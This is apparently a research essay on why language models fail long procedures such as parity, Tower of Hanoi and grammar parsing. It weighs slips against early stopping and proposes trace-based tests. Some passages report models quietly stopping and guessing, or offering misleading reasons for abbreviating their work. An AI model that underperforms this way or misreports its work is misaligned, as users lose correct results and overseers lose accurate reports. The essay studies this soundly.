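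Newer models also make larger errors on longer problems. *Grid-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict a grid after a series of events. When GPT-5.6 Sol got the grid wrong, the median number of wrong cells was 2 after one event, 4 after sixteen and 33 after sixty-four. Accumulating errors would cause this, but so would failing to update the grid after some point, because the model would then miss more changes in a longer series.

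### Failures that slips don't explain

A model that writes 40 correct lines for a 100-bit string and then answers has made no errors in the steps it performed. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ assumes that the model performed all n steps, so it can't account for early answers. It also can't account for an answer that contradicts the model's own correct steps.

The size of the errors matters too. If a model counts 300 letters and has a 1% chance of missing or double-counting each one, its total will usually be right or off by one or two. It would practically never be exactly 100 too low, as Gemini 3.7 Flash's totals repeatedly were. A model that counted in hundreds could make this error by skipping one group, but random slips wouldn't produce the same error so often.

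Reasoning traces from other tasks show a similar mixture. *TopoBench* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, defines a state-tracking failure as a mismatch between the board the model reports and the moves it has just stated. This error, which is very close to a slip, appeared in 18% of the cases analysed. In 32%, the model settled on a provably wrong arrangement and persisted with it. *AlgBench* (2026) has separate labels for models that replace the requested algorithm with a direct formula, refuse to perform its steps, or guess.

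### A test on the trace

To tell slips from skipped steps in parity, a tester could ask for one line per bit, giving its position, its value and the running parity. A program can then compare every line with the string and with the line above. The two explanations predict different records:

| What the tester checks | The model slips | The model skips steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | One for every bit | Fewer than the number of bits |
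| Wrong lines | Scattered through the run | Possibly none among those written |
| Final answer | Matches the last line | Need not follow from a complete run |
| Accuracy over many strings | Close to (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2 | No fixed relation to that formula |

The tester can measure e directly as the share of lines that don't follow from the string and the line above, which leaves the formula with no adjustable parameters. If one line in 100 is wrong and the model gets 90% of 100-bit parities right, its answers can't all come from the written steps. The tester can also flip one running value partway through and let the model continue. If the model is carrying out the steps from there, the final answer should flip too. If the answer doesn't change, either the model corrected the altered value, which the later lines would show, or it got the answer some other way.

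Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, made a similar comparison on MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. Their version takes 196 calls to software tools over 64 rounds. The tools do the arithmetic, and the model, gpt-oss-120b, must call them in order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. A program compares each call with a correct run and finds the first difference. It then puts that single error into an otherwise correct calculation and computes the resulting code, which separates a new mistake from the later errors it causes.

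With one provider, 34 of 105 sessions produced a code, and 21 of the codes were right. Pai and Xian describe these counts as provisional, and the other 71 sessions include development runs that they stopped themselves. The 34 finished runs alone would suggest that the model slips about once in 400 calls. The model did slip in the traces, most often by putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. But seven of the long runs that failed skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did. Nearly half of the sessions that never produced a code stopped within the first 24 calls.

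## Fourth explanation: models stop before steps they could perform

According to the fourth explanation, models stop before steps they could have performed correctly. For example, a model might make 24 of the 196 calls that MD5 requires, all correctly, and then stop. It guesses, writes "and so on" or calls the procedure too long, and its answer is wrong because of the steps it left out. This can be called "unwillingness", which doesn't have to involve anything like a wish and means only that the model would have continued correctly under a different prompt or setting.

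### Shorter reasoning on longer puzzles

The best-known evidence comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The researchers ran each model 25 times at every puzzle size and checked each move with a simulator.

| Puzzle | Task | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
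| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Make red and blue checkers swap sides | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
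| Blocks World | Rearrange stacked blocks into a given order | By 30 blocks |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all now old. They wrote more reasoning as a puzzle grew, but began to write less near the size where accuracy collapsed. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 were then still far below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

Slips alone don't explain this fall, because a model that works through every move, however badly, has to write more as the puzzle grows. But Shojaee and colleagues measured the reasoning before the answer, and the full list of moves belongs in the answer. A model that recognised the Tower of Hanoi could have written the moves there without working through them first. Some failures also occurred without the model stopping early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on a wrong solution early and spent the rest of its reasoning on it.

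A fixed error rate per move also has trouble explaining where the first wrong move occurs. With 8 disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50, and with 10 disks, around move 100 of 1,023. Yet with 12 disks, models sometimes failed before move 50. If every move had the same chance of error, the first error would tend to come at about the same place in all of these puzzles. Randomness in choosing tokens wasn't the cause, since DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at 8 disks when it always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, it solved 18% of the 8-disk puzzles.

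### When the prompt contains the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt. It moves n disks by moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and moving the n − 1 back on top of it. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks as before. The researchers had expected an improvement, because following an algorithm should take much less work than finding one. They concluded that the models have trouble executing steps as well as devising them.

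Critics replied that the models already knew this famous algorithm, so the pseudocode added nothing. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real improvement. But their algorithm for Checker Jumping is a search. The model has to find each move by trying every possibility and backing up from dead ends, which could take far more writing than the 24 moves of the solution. Pushkin and Abbé's version of the same puzzle, with the winning strategy in the prompt, is a better test of execution.

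Both prompts also made using the algorithm optional, so the result doesn't show whether the model followed the steps and failed or never started them. It does show that having the procedure in the prompt isn't enough for the model to carry it out.

### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply. Lawsen wrote it with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which he thought had done enough to be first author. According to The Decoder, he has since said that the paper was a joke, that it is full of errors, and that he never meant it as a genuine rebuttal. Its main objections can still be checked one by one.

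The objection about output limits depends on how often a model writes the list of moves. A corrected version, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), puts the cost at 10 tokens per move. One complete list for 8 disks then takes 2,550 tokens, about 4% of the limit. For 12 disks it takes 40,950, which still fits, and for 13 it takes 81,910, which doesn't. The comment also considers a model that repeats the whole list so far at every step. Over M moves that comes to:

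10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) ≈ 5M² tokens

For 8 disks this is about 325,000 tokens, far over the limit. The prompt did ask for a complete list of moves with each solution the model considered, but that is one list per attempt, and 25 such lists would fit within the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on up to 8 disks with a limit of only 30,000 tokens. No reply reached that limit, and the models still collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. The objection was therefore correct for the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain why the collapse begins at smaller ones.

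Some models did leave moves out. 9to5Mac (2025) reports that Lawsen pointed to replies containing the sentence "The pattern continues, but I'll stop here to save tokens." This is the most direct evidence for the fourth explanation in the dispute, but it doesn't show how common such replies are. The stated reason may also not be the real one, since a model's account of its behaviour can be unrelated to the process that produced it. Stopping early would leave the earlier moves correct, so it can't explain an illegal move at step 40 unless the model had already stopped working out the moves and was writing plausible ones.

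Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues had kept the boat at three seats as the number of pairs grew, and three seats are too few for six or more pairs. They removed those cases, but point out that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs, where a solution exists.

Lawsen also objected that the grading counted practical limits as failures of reasoning. The grader accepted only a list of moves, so a model that replied with a correct program for generating the list would have received no credit. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. The objection has little force on the question of whether models carry out procedures they can describe, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi describes the procedure very precisely, and the test was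 whether the model would perform it.

### A few moves at a time

The length of the answer can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed when each reply needed only a few moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested it on the Tower of Hanoi with 3 to 10 disks. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt continued from where the model had left off. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks.

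At 8 disks and above, the average number of tokens per request also fell. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take this as a sign that the model implicitly recognised that it couldn't solve the puzzle. That is possible, but the average could also have fallen because runs on large puzzles failed early. It would then come mostly from the opening requests, which may need less reasoning than later ones.

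They also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair had difficulty with only 4 disks. In most trials it made no illegal moves and produced a long conversation, but it went back and forth between positions without finishing. Su and colleagues saw the same looping when they let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move per call in a simulated puzzle. The software showed each new position and blocked illegal moves, so the models no longer had to track the disks. Their performance collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. With 8 disks, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. The models had a command for ending the game at any point, but Su and colleagues associate the collapse with loops. Their figures come from single runs, so the exact size at which each model failed may not be reliable.

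Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't stop just because a solution is long. In River Crossing with a four-seat boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take up to 200 moves, because each move was easy to find. Its hardest cases were much smaller puzzles, with four and five pairs and a three-seat boat, and it spent the most tokens on those.

These follow-ups weaken the case that models fail the Tower of Hanoi by stopping before steps they could perform. Short requests and an external record of the position should have made it easy to continue, but the models still made mistakes.

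### From rules to guesses

A test with a one-word answer would be cleaner, because the model would have no long output to cut short. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test. The model sees a grammar, which is a list of rules for rewriting symbols, and a string, and has to say whether the grammar generates the string. For example, suppose S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become the words t43, t51, t66 and t72 respectively. Starting from S, these rules produce only "t43 t51 t66 t72".

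Petty and colleagues tested eight models on 200 random grammars, with up to several hundred rules each and strings of up to 50 symbols. OpenAI's o3 did best at 70%, and the others scored between 48% and 63%. Guessing would give 50%. The models could parse short strings. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, listed the ways to split a five-symbol string and found a complete derivation.

The models guessed more often on longer strings. The number of steps in standard methods for this task grows with the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the steps by eight. But the models' output grew slowly, peaked at about a tenth of the limit and then shrank. At close to the same lengths, the three GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, switched from applying the rules to guessing. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". For strings of 50 symbols, the two smaller GPT-4.1 models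 answered yes to nearly everything, while the largest usually answered no at any length.

One trace from a small DeepSeek model shows how such a switch can happen. The model proposed a sound method, starting from the string and working back through the rules. It then turned to the string's length, which was irrelevant, and wrote "Let me count these: 41 tokens" without counting them. It observed that 41 is odd, but the string it had just copied out has 46 symbols, an even number.

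The evidence for the switch is good but indirect. GPT-5 classified the replies, and on a sample of 62 it agreed with the majority of human judges 83% of the time. It had to classify a reply as rule-based only if the reply contained no guesswork, so a reply that began with the rules and switched to guessing halfway counts as guessing. That suits a study of early stopping, but it doesn't show how far each model got. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, so Petty and colleagues infer the switch from the number of tokens, arguing that these models wrote too little to have done anything but guess. That claim is too strong for individual strings, because some can be rejected quickly, for example if no rule allows a string to begin with t51. It is reasonable as a description of the average, given that accuracy also fell.

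Petty and colleagues also say the models could succeed on these problems with better strategies, but they didn't make a model continue past the point where it began to guess. If a model uses a tenth of its limit at the peak and the work grows with the cube of the length, continuing would help only until the strings were just over twice as long as those at the peak. On longer strings the model can't finish by the standard method, and guessing is a sensible response.

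At ten tokens per bit, computing the parity of 100 bits takes about 1,000 tokens, and 200 bits takes about 2,000. So if a model guesses the parity of 100 bits with tens of thousands of tokens left, it didn't stop for lack of tokens. However, Petty and colleagues didn't test parity, and they ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so their results don't establish what current models do on either task.

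### Why a model might stop

Training could teach a model to stop if long answers cost it reward. Suppose a developer gives 1 for a correct parity and subtracts a small amount λ for every token. With a slip rate of e per bit and t tokens per bit, the expected rewards are:

work through the string: (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2 − λtn

guess at once: 1/2

Working through the string is worthwhile as long as (1 − 2e)ⁿ/2 is greater than λtn. With e = 1%, t = 10 and λ = 0.0001, that holds up to 86 bits. A model that had learned this trade-off perfectly would write 860 tokens for 86 bits and almost nothing for 87. Its written reasoning would grow with the length of the string and then drop sharply, much as happened with the puzzles and the grammars. If the model never made an error, working through the string would be worthwhile up to 499 bits.

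On this account, the third and fourth explanations are compatible, because a model that makes more errors has more reason to stop early. The account also predicts a difference between parity and majority. On random 101-bit strings, a model that counts the first 51 bits and reports which digit is ahead gets majority right about 75% of the time, but a model that stops partway through a parity calculation can do no better than guess. A model under pressure to keep its output short should therefore stop partway through majority questions, and either finish parity questions or not begin them.

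All of this is conjecture, because none of these experiments changed how a model was rewarded for the length of its responses. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same problems, penalize only one for long responses, and compare how many steps each writes as the strings get longer.

Effort settings, which let a user ask for more or less reasoning, are easier to study because a tester can change them without retraining the model. The results so far give little support to the idea that a low setting causes the failures. Shojaee and colleagues ran o3-mini at medium and high effort, and its accuracy collapsed at both. More effort also did little to improve o3's accuracy at counting items in a list. Completed steps were not counted in either experiment, so a higher setting may have produced more checking or false starts without making the models finish the procedure.

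Models may also learn to abbreviate from text written by people. A textbook might print the Tower of Hanoi moves for three or four disks and leave the rest to the reader, and a model trained on such text may then write "the pattern continues" instead of listing every move. This explanation is plausible but untested here. Abbreviation makes sense when the rest of a list is obvious, so if the explanation is right, models should stop early more often on a string of a hundred ones, whose running parity alternates, than on a hundred random bits.

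Instructions to be brief have the clearest effect, because some prompts forbid written steps altogether. When Dai and Fan asked for one integer and no explanation, a model without reasoning could not list anything, so its wrong answer isn't evidence about whether it was willing to. The prompts in the puzzle experiments, however, asked for complete lists of moves. Reasoning shrank even in DeepSeek-R1, which Shojaee and colleagues ran on their own servers, so a provider's hidden instruction to be brief can't fully explain the result.

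### Telling unwillingness from inability

Suppose a model writes 40 correct lines of a 100-bit parity calculation and then answers. A tester can raise the token limit, ask the model to continue from its correct lines, or change only the effort setting.

Raising the token limit is the simplest test, but it helps only if the limit was the problem. If the reply was well short of the old limit and doesn't get longer under the new one, something else made the model stop. If it gets longer and the answer is still wrong, the model used its available tokens poorly. Dai and Fan found many such cases among counting models, which failed without stopping early. Some recounted the same short row until they ran out of tokens.

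Asking the model to continue is more informative. The tester gives back the 40 correct lines and asks for line 41, then line 42, and so on. If the model gets these right about as often as the first 40, it had stopped before steps it could perform. Goedecke's experience with French number names fits this explanation, since ChatGPT 4o objected to writing the whole list but kept going when told to continue. The Tower of Hanoi experiment in short stages fits inability better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was repeatedly asked to continue and still failed.

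A model made to continue to the end can still give the wrong answer, because its errors accumulate. At 99% accuracy per line, the final parity after the 60 remaining lines would be right in only about 65% of runs. Comparing the model's accuracy when it stops by itself with its accuracy when it has to finish shows how much of its error comes from stopping.

Another way to tell the explanations apart is to change the effort setting while keeping the string and the rest of the prompt the same. If higher effort produces more lines with the same error rate per line, the model had been leaving out steps at lower effort. If the list is complete at every setting but the lines become more accurate, the model had been making mistakes in the steps it wrote out.

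When a model's reasoning is hidden, testers can only count its tokens, as Petty and colleagues did with o3. If a model uses 300 tokens to find the parity of either 50 bits or 500, it can't be writing down every running value for the longer string. Testers can conclude much less from a high count, because a model can use thousands of tokens without working through the string once.

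## Does telling a model how to decompose make it do so?

A user who suspects that a model skips steps can tell it which steps to perform. Some prompts only ask for steps, while others fix what the model has to write at each one. For parity, the range looks like this:

| Guidance | Example for parity | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A request for steps | "Think step by step" | The method and how much of it to write |
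| A named method | "Keep a running parity from left to right" | How to do each step and how many to write |
| Pseudocode | Start at 0, and for each bit flip the value if the bit is 1 | Whether to write the steps out |
| A worked example | The full working for another string | Whether to keep to the pattern on a longer string |
| A required line for every step | Position, bit and running parity, for all bits | Only the contents of each line |

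The four explanations predict different results as the guidance gets stricter. If models fail because they answer in a single forward pass, any prompt that produces enough written steps should help. If stating and performing a procedure are separate abilities, a rule in the prompt may change little, but a worked example should help because it shows the procedure being carried out. If models make occasional mistakes in the steps, accuracy will keep falling with length even under the strictest prompt. If they stop early, requiring them to write out each line should help most.

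### Worked examples and separate prompts

The direct evidence on parity comes from *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-Context Learning* (2022), in which Zhou, Nova and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt that spelled out every step of an algorithm. On long parity problems, they reported about a tenth as many errors as with the best earlier prompts. So a language model of that time could carry out a parity procedure much better after seeing one performed in full. This fits both the first and the second explanation, because a worked example demonstrates the procedure and also makes the model write more steps.

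Least-to-most prompting, from the same period, has a model break a question into easier ones and answer them in order, using each answer to work out the next. For parity, the model could find the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, which is the running-value method again.

In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave each kind of step its own prompt. One prompt produced the list of subtasks, and others, each with its own examples, carried them out. The researchers tested this on GPT-3 with questions such as what the fourth letters of "Herbert", "Alexander" and "Simon" are. The model had trouble picking out a letter by its position, so they split that step further. One prompt listed the letters with their numbers, (H, 1), (e, 2), (r, 3) and so on, and another found the letter with the requested number.

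Khot and colleagues also wrote the same procedure into a single prompt as a worked example, but separate prompts still worked better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because the separate prompts could also include more examples of each small step. It does show that a model given a full worked example of the right decomposition can still perform it less well than when it sees one step at a time.

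A decomposition prompt also has to specify correctly what to compute for each piece of the input. A model that exactly followed a prompt to compute block majorities instead of counts would give wrong answers.

### Following up to 95 stated steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested strict guidance in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. They gave 15 open models a complete arithmetic procedure and two starting numbers. Each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two earlier values, and the model had to return the last result. The 55,000 examples used procedures of 5 to 95 steps, in increments of 10. They told the models to perform the steps in order and show every intermediate value.

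Averaged over the models, the first answer was correct 63% of the time for 5 steps and 20% of the time for 95. A single constant error rate can't produce both figures. If 63% of five-step runs succeed, each step succeeds about 91.2% of the time, and the success rate for 95 steps should be:

0.63^(95/5) = 0.63¹⁹ ≈ 0.00015, or 0.015%

The reported 20% is more than a thousand times higher. This does not by itself refute the third explanation, because averaging over models with different error rates can produce the same pattern. Suppose one model gets each step wrong 1% of the time and another 20% of the time. They solve 95% and 33% of the five-step procedures, an average of 64%. At 95 steps they solve 38% and practically none, an average of 19%. Each model's error rate is constant, but the average falls much more slowly than the formula predicts.

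The 15 models' accuracy over all lengths ranged from 1.5% for Mistral-7B, an older model, to 60% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If each model had a constant error rate that matched its overall accuracy, average accuracy would fall from about 75% to 13%. That is far closer to the reported fall, though still steeper.

The curves for individual models show where the rest of the difference may come from. For each model, the table gives the constant error rate that would match its overall accuracy and the fall in accuracy that this rate would cause.

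| Model | Overall accuracy | Matching error rate per step | Predicted at 5 steps | Predicted at 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60% | 1.1% | 95% | 34% |
| Magistral-Small | 47% | 1.7% | 92% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20% | 4.9% | 78% | 1% |

Panda and colleagues report falls of more than 55 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and the small DeepSeek model, which is consistent with constant error rates. But constant rates also predict a larger fall for Magistral than for gpt-oss-120b, and gpt-oss-120b was among the six models that fell most while Magistral was not. Magistral's results on separate operations may explain this mismatch. Its accuracy on addition and subtraction stayed high up to about 75 steps and then dropped, while its accuracy on multiplication, division and mixed procedures declined gradually. A model's overall curve therefore averages tasks on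 which accuracy declines differently, and a constant error rate would not produce a long level stretch followed by a drop on any of them.

In some procedures, the later steps are also harder. Repeated multiplication led to answers as large as 10¹⁹⁰, so a late step could require multiplying a number with more than a hundred digits. Accuracy was 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Parity steps don't get harder in this way, because the running value is always one bit.

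Accuracy also fell when a step could draw on any of the last seven values, averaging 24 points lower than when it needed only the most recent result. Computing parity resembles the easier version, since each step uses the latest running value and one new bit. Counting several words at once is closer to the harder version because the model has to return to totals it hasn't updated recently.

### Missing answers, early answers and missing steps

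Some models gave no answer at all in the required format. On average, this became 24.6 percentage points more common between 5 and 95 steps. Under-execution rose in every model, by an average of about 25 points. Four of the models whose accuracy fell by more than 55 points had very different problems:

| Model | Rise in missing answers (points) | Rise in under-execution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.8 | 45.8 |
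| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4.4 | 53.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.3 | 2.7 |

The small DeepSeek model increasingly failed to answer, while Qwen3-4B almost always answered but left out steps. Kimi K2.5's accuracy fell by more than 55 points. Its missing answers and missing steps increased too little to explain that fall easily, so it probably also made mistakes in the steps it wrote. Three models still wrote the full number of steps on most long procedures, but their accuracy continued to fall. Panda and colleagues avoid causal claims in their main text, but in one figure caption they attribute errors on long procedures mainly to incomplete execution, which may be true of some models but is doubtful for others.

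The figures for under-execution also depend on how steps were counted, which was done by a program that looked for the word "Step" followed by a number. Mistral-7B wrote out one procedure correctly as a numbered list without that word, so the program counted no steps. Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also labelled the two inputs as steps, so it wrote seven steps for a five-step procedure. Differences in labelling are unlikely to explain a steady rise in under-execution with length, but they make the exact rates unreliable.

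The prompt may have caused some of the missing steps. It asked for all intermediate values but then required the output to contain only the tagged answer, and no model can do both. gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate of the 15 models, often gave only the answer, as the second instruction required. It often left out the steps even on short procedures, so its small rise in under-execution on longer ones is weak evidence of how length affects it.

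An early answer is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Panda and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B and two other models typically wrote all the steps before answering, often within the first 100 to 200 tokens, and kept writing long afterward. At ten tokens per step, 200 tokens hold only about 20 steps, so the longest procedures can't fit in that space. Models rarely corrected themselves after a wrong first answer. Accepting any of a model's answers instead of only the first raised average accuracy by 0.03 percentage points.

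One published example shows how little an answer can reveal about the steps. With inputs x = 8 and y = 7, the procedure is:

S₃ = x + y, S₄ = S₃ − y, S₅ = S₄ − y, S₆ = S₄ − y, S₇ = y + S₅

The correct answer is 8. Mistral-7B answered 12, then listed every value correctly up to S₇ = 8, and then answered 12 again, so a slip in the steps can't explain its error. Olmo-3-7B-Think answered 42, a number that appeared in the prompt only as an example of the answer format. But the paper also shows the model working through the same procedure and reaching 8.

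gpt-oss-120b answered 8 with no visible working. But this procedure simplifies to x, because each y that goes in comes out again, so a model could get it right by algebra, or even by repeating the first input. Long additions seem to have a shortcut as well. The largest answer in the addition set is about 9,560, which is what 95 additions of a number just over 100 or a little under it would give. If most steps add the same input again, one multiplication replaces them all. High accuracy on 95 additions would then not show that a model had performed 95 steps.

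### When the stated rules contradict familiar ones

A better test of whether a model follows the prompt is to give it a rule that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a small version of the programming language C. In their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, a model is given a program and formal rules for what each symbol does, and must give the final values of the variables.

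In the swapped version, familiar symbols trade meanings, so x + y means subtraction and "less than" means "greater than". In another version, symbols from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the familiar ones, so the model can learn their meanings only from the rules. The table shows the percentage of human-written programs for which each model predicted the correct final values, with the rules written in one of the benchmark's two notations.

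| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, answering directly | 32 | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, with written reasoning | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Written reasoning tripled Llama's score under the standard rules but didn't help when the meanings were swapped. Yet Llama solved almost half of the programs with unfamiliar symbols, so it could apply rules from the prompt when it had no habitual meanings for the symbols. Random slips or stopping early would have lowered scores similarly under the standard and swapped rules. The most natural reading is that the model performed the steps with the old meanings, and that writing out more steps only made it apply those meanings more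 thoroughly.

In a separate multiple-choice test, nearly all the models matched formal rules, including the swapped ones, to plain English descriptions almost perfectly. This is good evidence for at least the relevant part of the second explanation, that a model can identify a rule correctly and then act on a different one.

Not every language model shows a large gap, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only one point when the meanings were swapped. Notation also matters, and a model that seems unable to follow swapped meanings may succeed when the rules are written differently. QwQ 32B scored 7% in the table, but 71% on swapped meanings when the rules were in the benchmark's other, coarser notation.

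Even the best models often failed on long programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues used a program to generate code with deep nesting and many dependencies between variables. On this code, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73% without any rules, 69% with the standard rules and 39% with swapped meanings. Giving the model the correct procedure therefore did not help on the hardest programs, and may have lowered its accuracy.

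In the strictest task, the model had to list every rule it applied and the values of the variables after each step. Only four of the 11 models ever produced a completely correct list, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 35%. Under the standard rules, it got 32% of the lists right but predicted 99% of the final values correctly, so a correct answer is much easier to get than a correct record of the official steps. The model may still have found the values by doing the steps, because one wrong rule number makes the whole list wrong. On a list of 20 entries, an error rate of 5.5% per entry would be enough to bring the score down to 32%.

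A version for parity would be easy to build. The prompt would say that a 0 flips the running value and a 1 leaves it alone, so the answer is the parity of the zeros rather than the ones. The strings must have odd length, because the stated rule and the familiar one then always give different answers, whereas they always agree on even-length strings. For 11000, the stated rule gives 1 and the familiar one gives 0. A model that followed the familiar rule without error would get every answer wrong, while one that guessed would get about half of them right.

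### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Reasoning models do most of their work before the reply, so a prompt that requires a line for each bit may have to control that earlier text. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. They paired 300 questions with simple instructions, such as to reason in a given language, in capital letters or without commas. Six open models complied 15.6% of the time when the instruction applied to their reasoning and 57.3% when the same instruction applied to the reply.

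Even 15.6% overstates the control, because the word limit was set so that a model ignoring it would still comply about a fifth of the time. Results also varied greatly between instructions. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language requested, but none of the six models ever reasoned in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format. When told to use fewer than five words to reason about 10 + 5, DeepSeek-R1 broke the limit in its first sentence, which restated the instruction: "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words."

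Models complied with the instructions less often on harder questions, and another round of conversation didn't easily fix this. Fine-tuning on reasoning that followed such instructions raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance from 11% to 27%.

Later models did no better in a larger set of tests. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that 13 reasoning models complied with instructions about how to reason between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, which introduces these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time with instructions such as "reason about a genetics problem without using the word 'chromosome'".

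Training may be part of the cause. OpenAI found that the compliance of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. If training rewards only the final answer, it does not reward keeping the reasoning in the form that a user asks for. Larger models complied somewhat more often, but all models complied less often when they reasoned for longer, which suggests that compliance may be lower on procedures with many steps.

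Most of these instructions concern how the text is written. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses eight of them, including writing in Spanish, avoiding the first person and numbering every sentence. Numbering comes closest to requiring a line for each bit, but none of the eight specifies a method. A model could ignore a request for capital letters and still follow the running-value method. The results are therefore weak evidence about decomposition, though they are good evidence that a tester can't rely on a model to write its reasoning in a format that a program can check.

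Asking for the lines in the reply should work better, since models obey instructions there much more often. But a reasoning model may have settled on an answer before it writes the first line, in which case the lines only report a result it already had. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt may also make a model less likely to follow an instruction such as "write one line per bit". *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that written reasoning could make them worse at following instructions, apparently because they paid less attention to the constraints in the prompt.

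### Guidance on counting tasks

On counting tasks, how strictly a prompt guides the model seems to matter less than whether each step gives the model something it can find again. GPT-4o succeeded on single words when simply asked to reason, while Gemini 1.5 failed on long rows of identical symbols even with worked examples. The models that Dai and Fan tested usually wrote down a correct counting rule, so naming the rule in the prompt would have added no new information.

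Results also vary for other procedures. Written steps were enough for Claude Sonnet 4 to multiply five-digit numbers, but pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi did not help reasoning models. Multiplication on paper has a fixed layout with a few short lines, while the Tower of Hanoi can take hundreds of moves.

The most promising prompt for parity would combine a worked example with a numbered line for every bit. The line numbers matter because writing "37" helps the model locate the thirty-seventh bit, if the string is also numbered or split into short groups. The model could instead rewrite the remaining string after each step, so that the next bit always comes first. This makes each lookup trivial but takes far more text. For 100 bits, the copies would contain 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 bits, and the model could drop a bit in any copy. A model could still stop early in either format, but the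 missing lines would be easy to see.

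## Does training on worked decompositions repair the failure?

Unlike prompting, scratchpad training changes the model's weights. It fine-tunes the model on examples that show the intermediate steps as well as the answer. For parity, each example would contain a string, its running parity and the final answer.

Training on worked decompositions may improve a model's accuracy on strings no longer than those it trained on. It may also help the model succeed on longer strings (length generalisation), and it may lead the model to write out the steps of tasks that were never in its training. Better accuracy on short strings doesn't guarantee either of the other two effects, and most experiments measure only how accuracy changes with length.

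### Why the steps are easier to learn than the answer

Suppose a network trains on random 100-bit strings labeled only with their final parity. Small adjustments to its weights almost never improve its answers, because a rule that uses 99 of the 100 bits does no better than guessing.

Theorists often study a harder version where the parity depends on only a hidden subset of the bits. If the subset contains 50 of 100 bits, there are about 10²⁹ candidates. Every wrong candidate gives the correct parity on exactly half of all strings, so a learner's errors don't show whether it is getting closer to the right one.

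The running values remove this difficulty. Starting from y₀ = 0, each one is:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ

Every target now depends on two bits instead of 100, so a table with four rows is enough to compute it. Even if the network had to find the right two bits among 100, there would be only 4,950 possible pairs.

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that some tasks that no efficient method can learn from answers alone become learnable by recurrent networks when the training data also contains the intermediate results. The proof requires that the number of subtasks grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, and that each subtask depend on a fixed number of earlier results. Parity meets both conditions.

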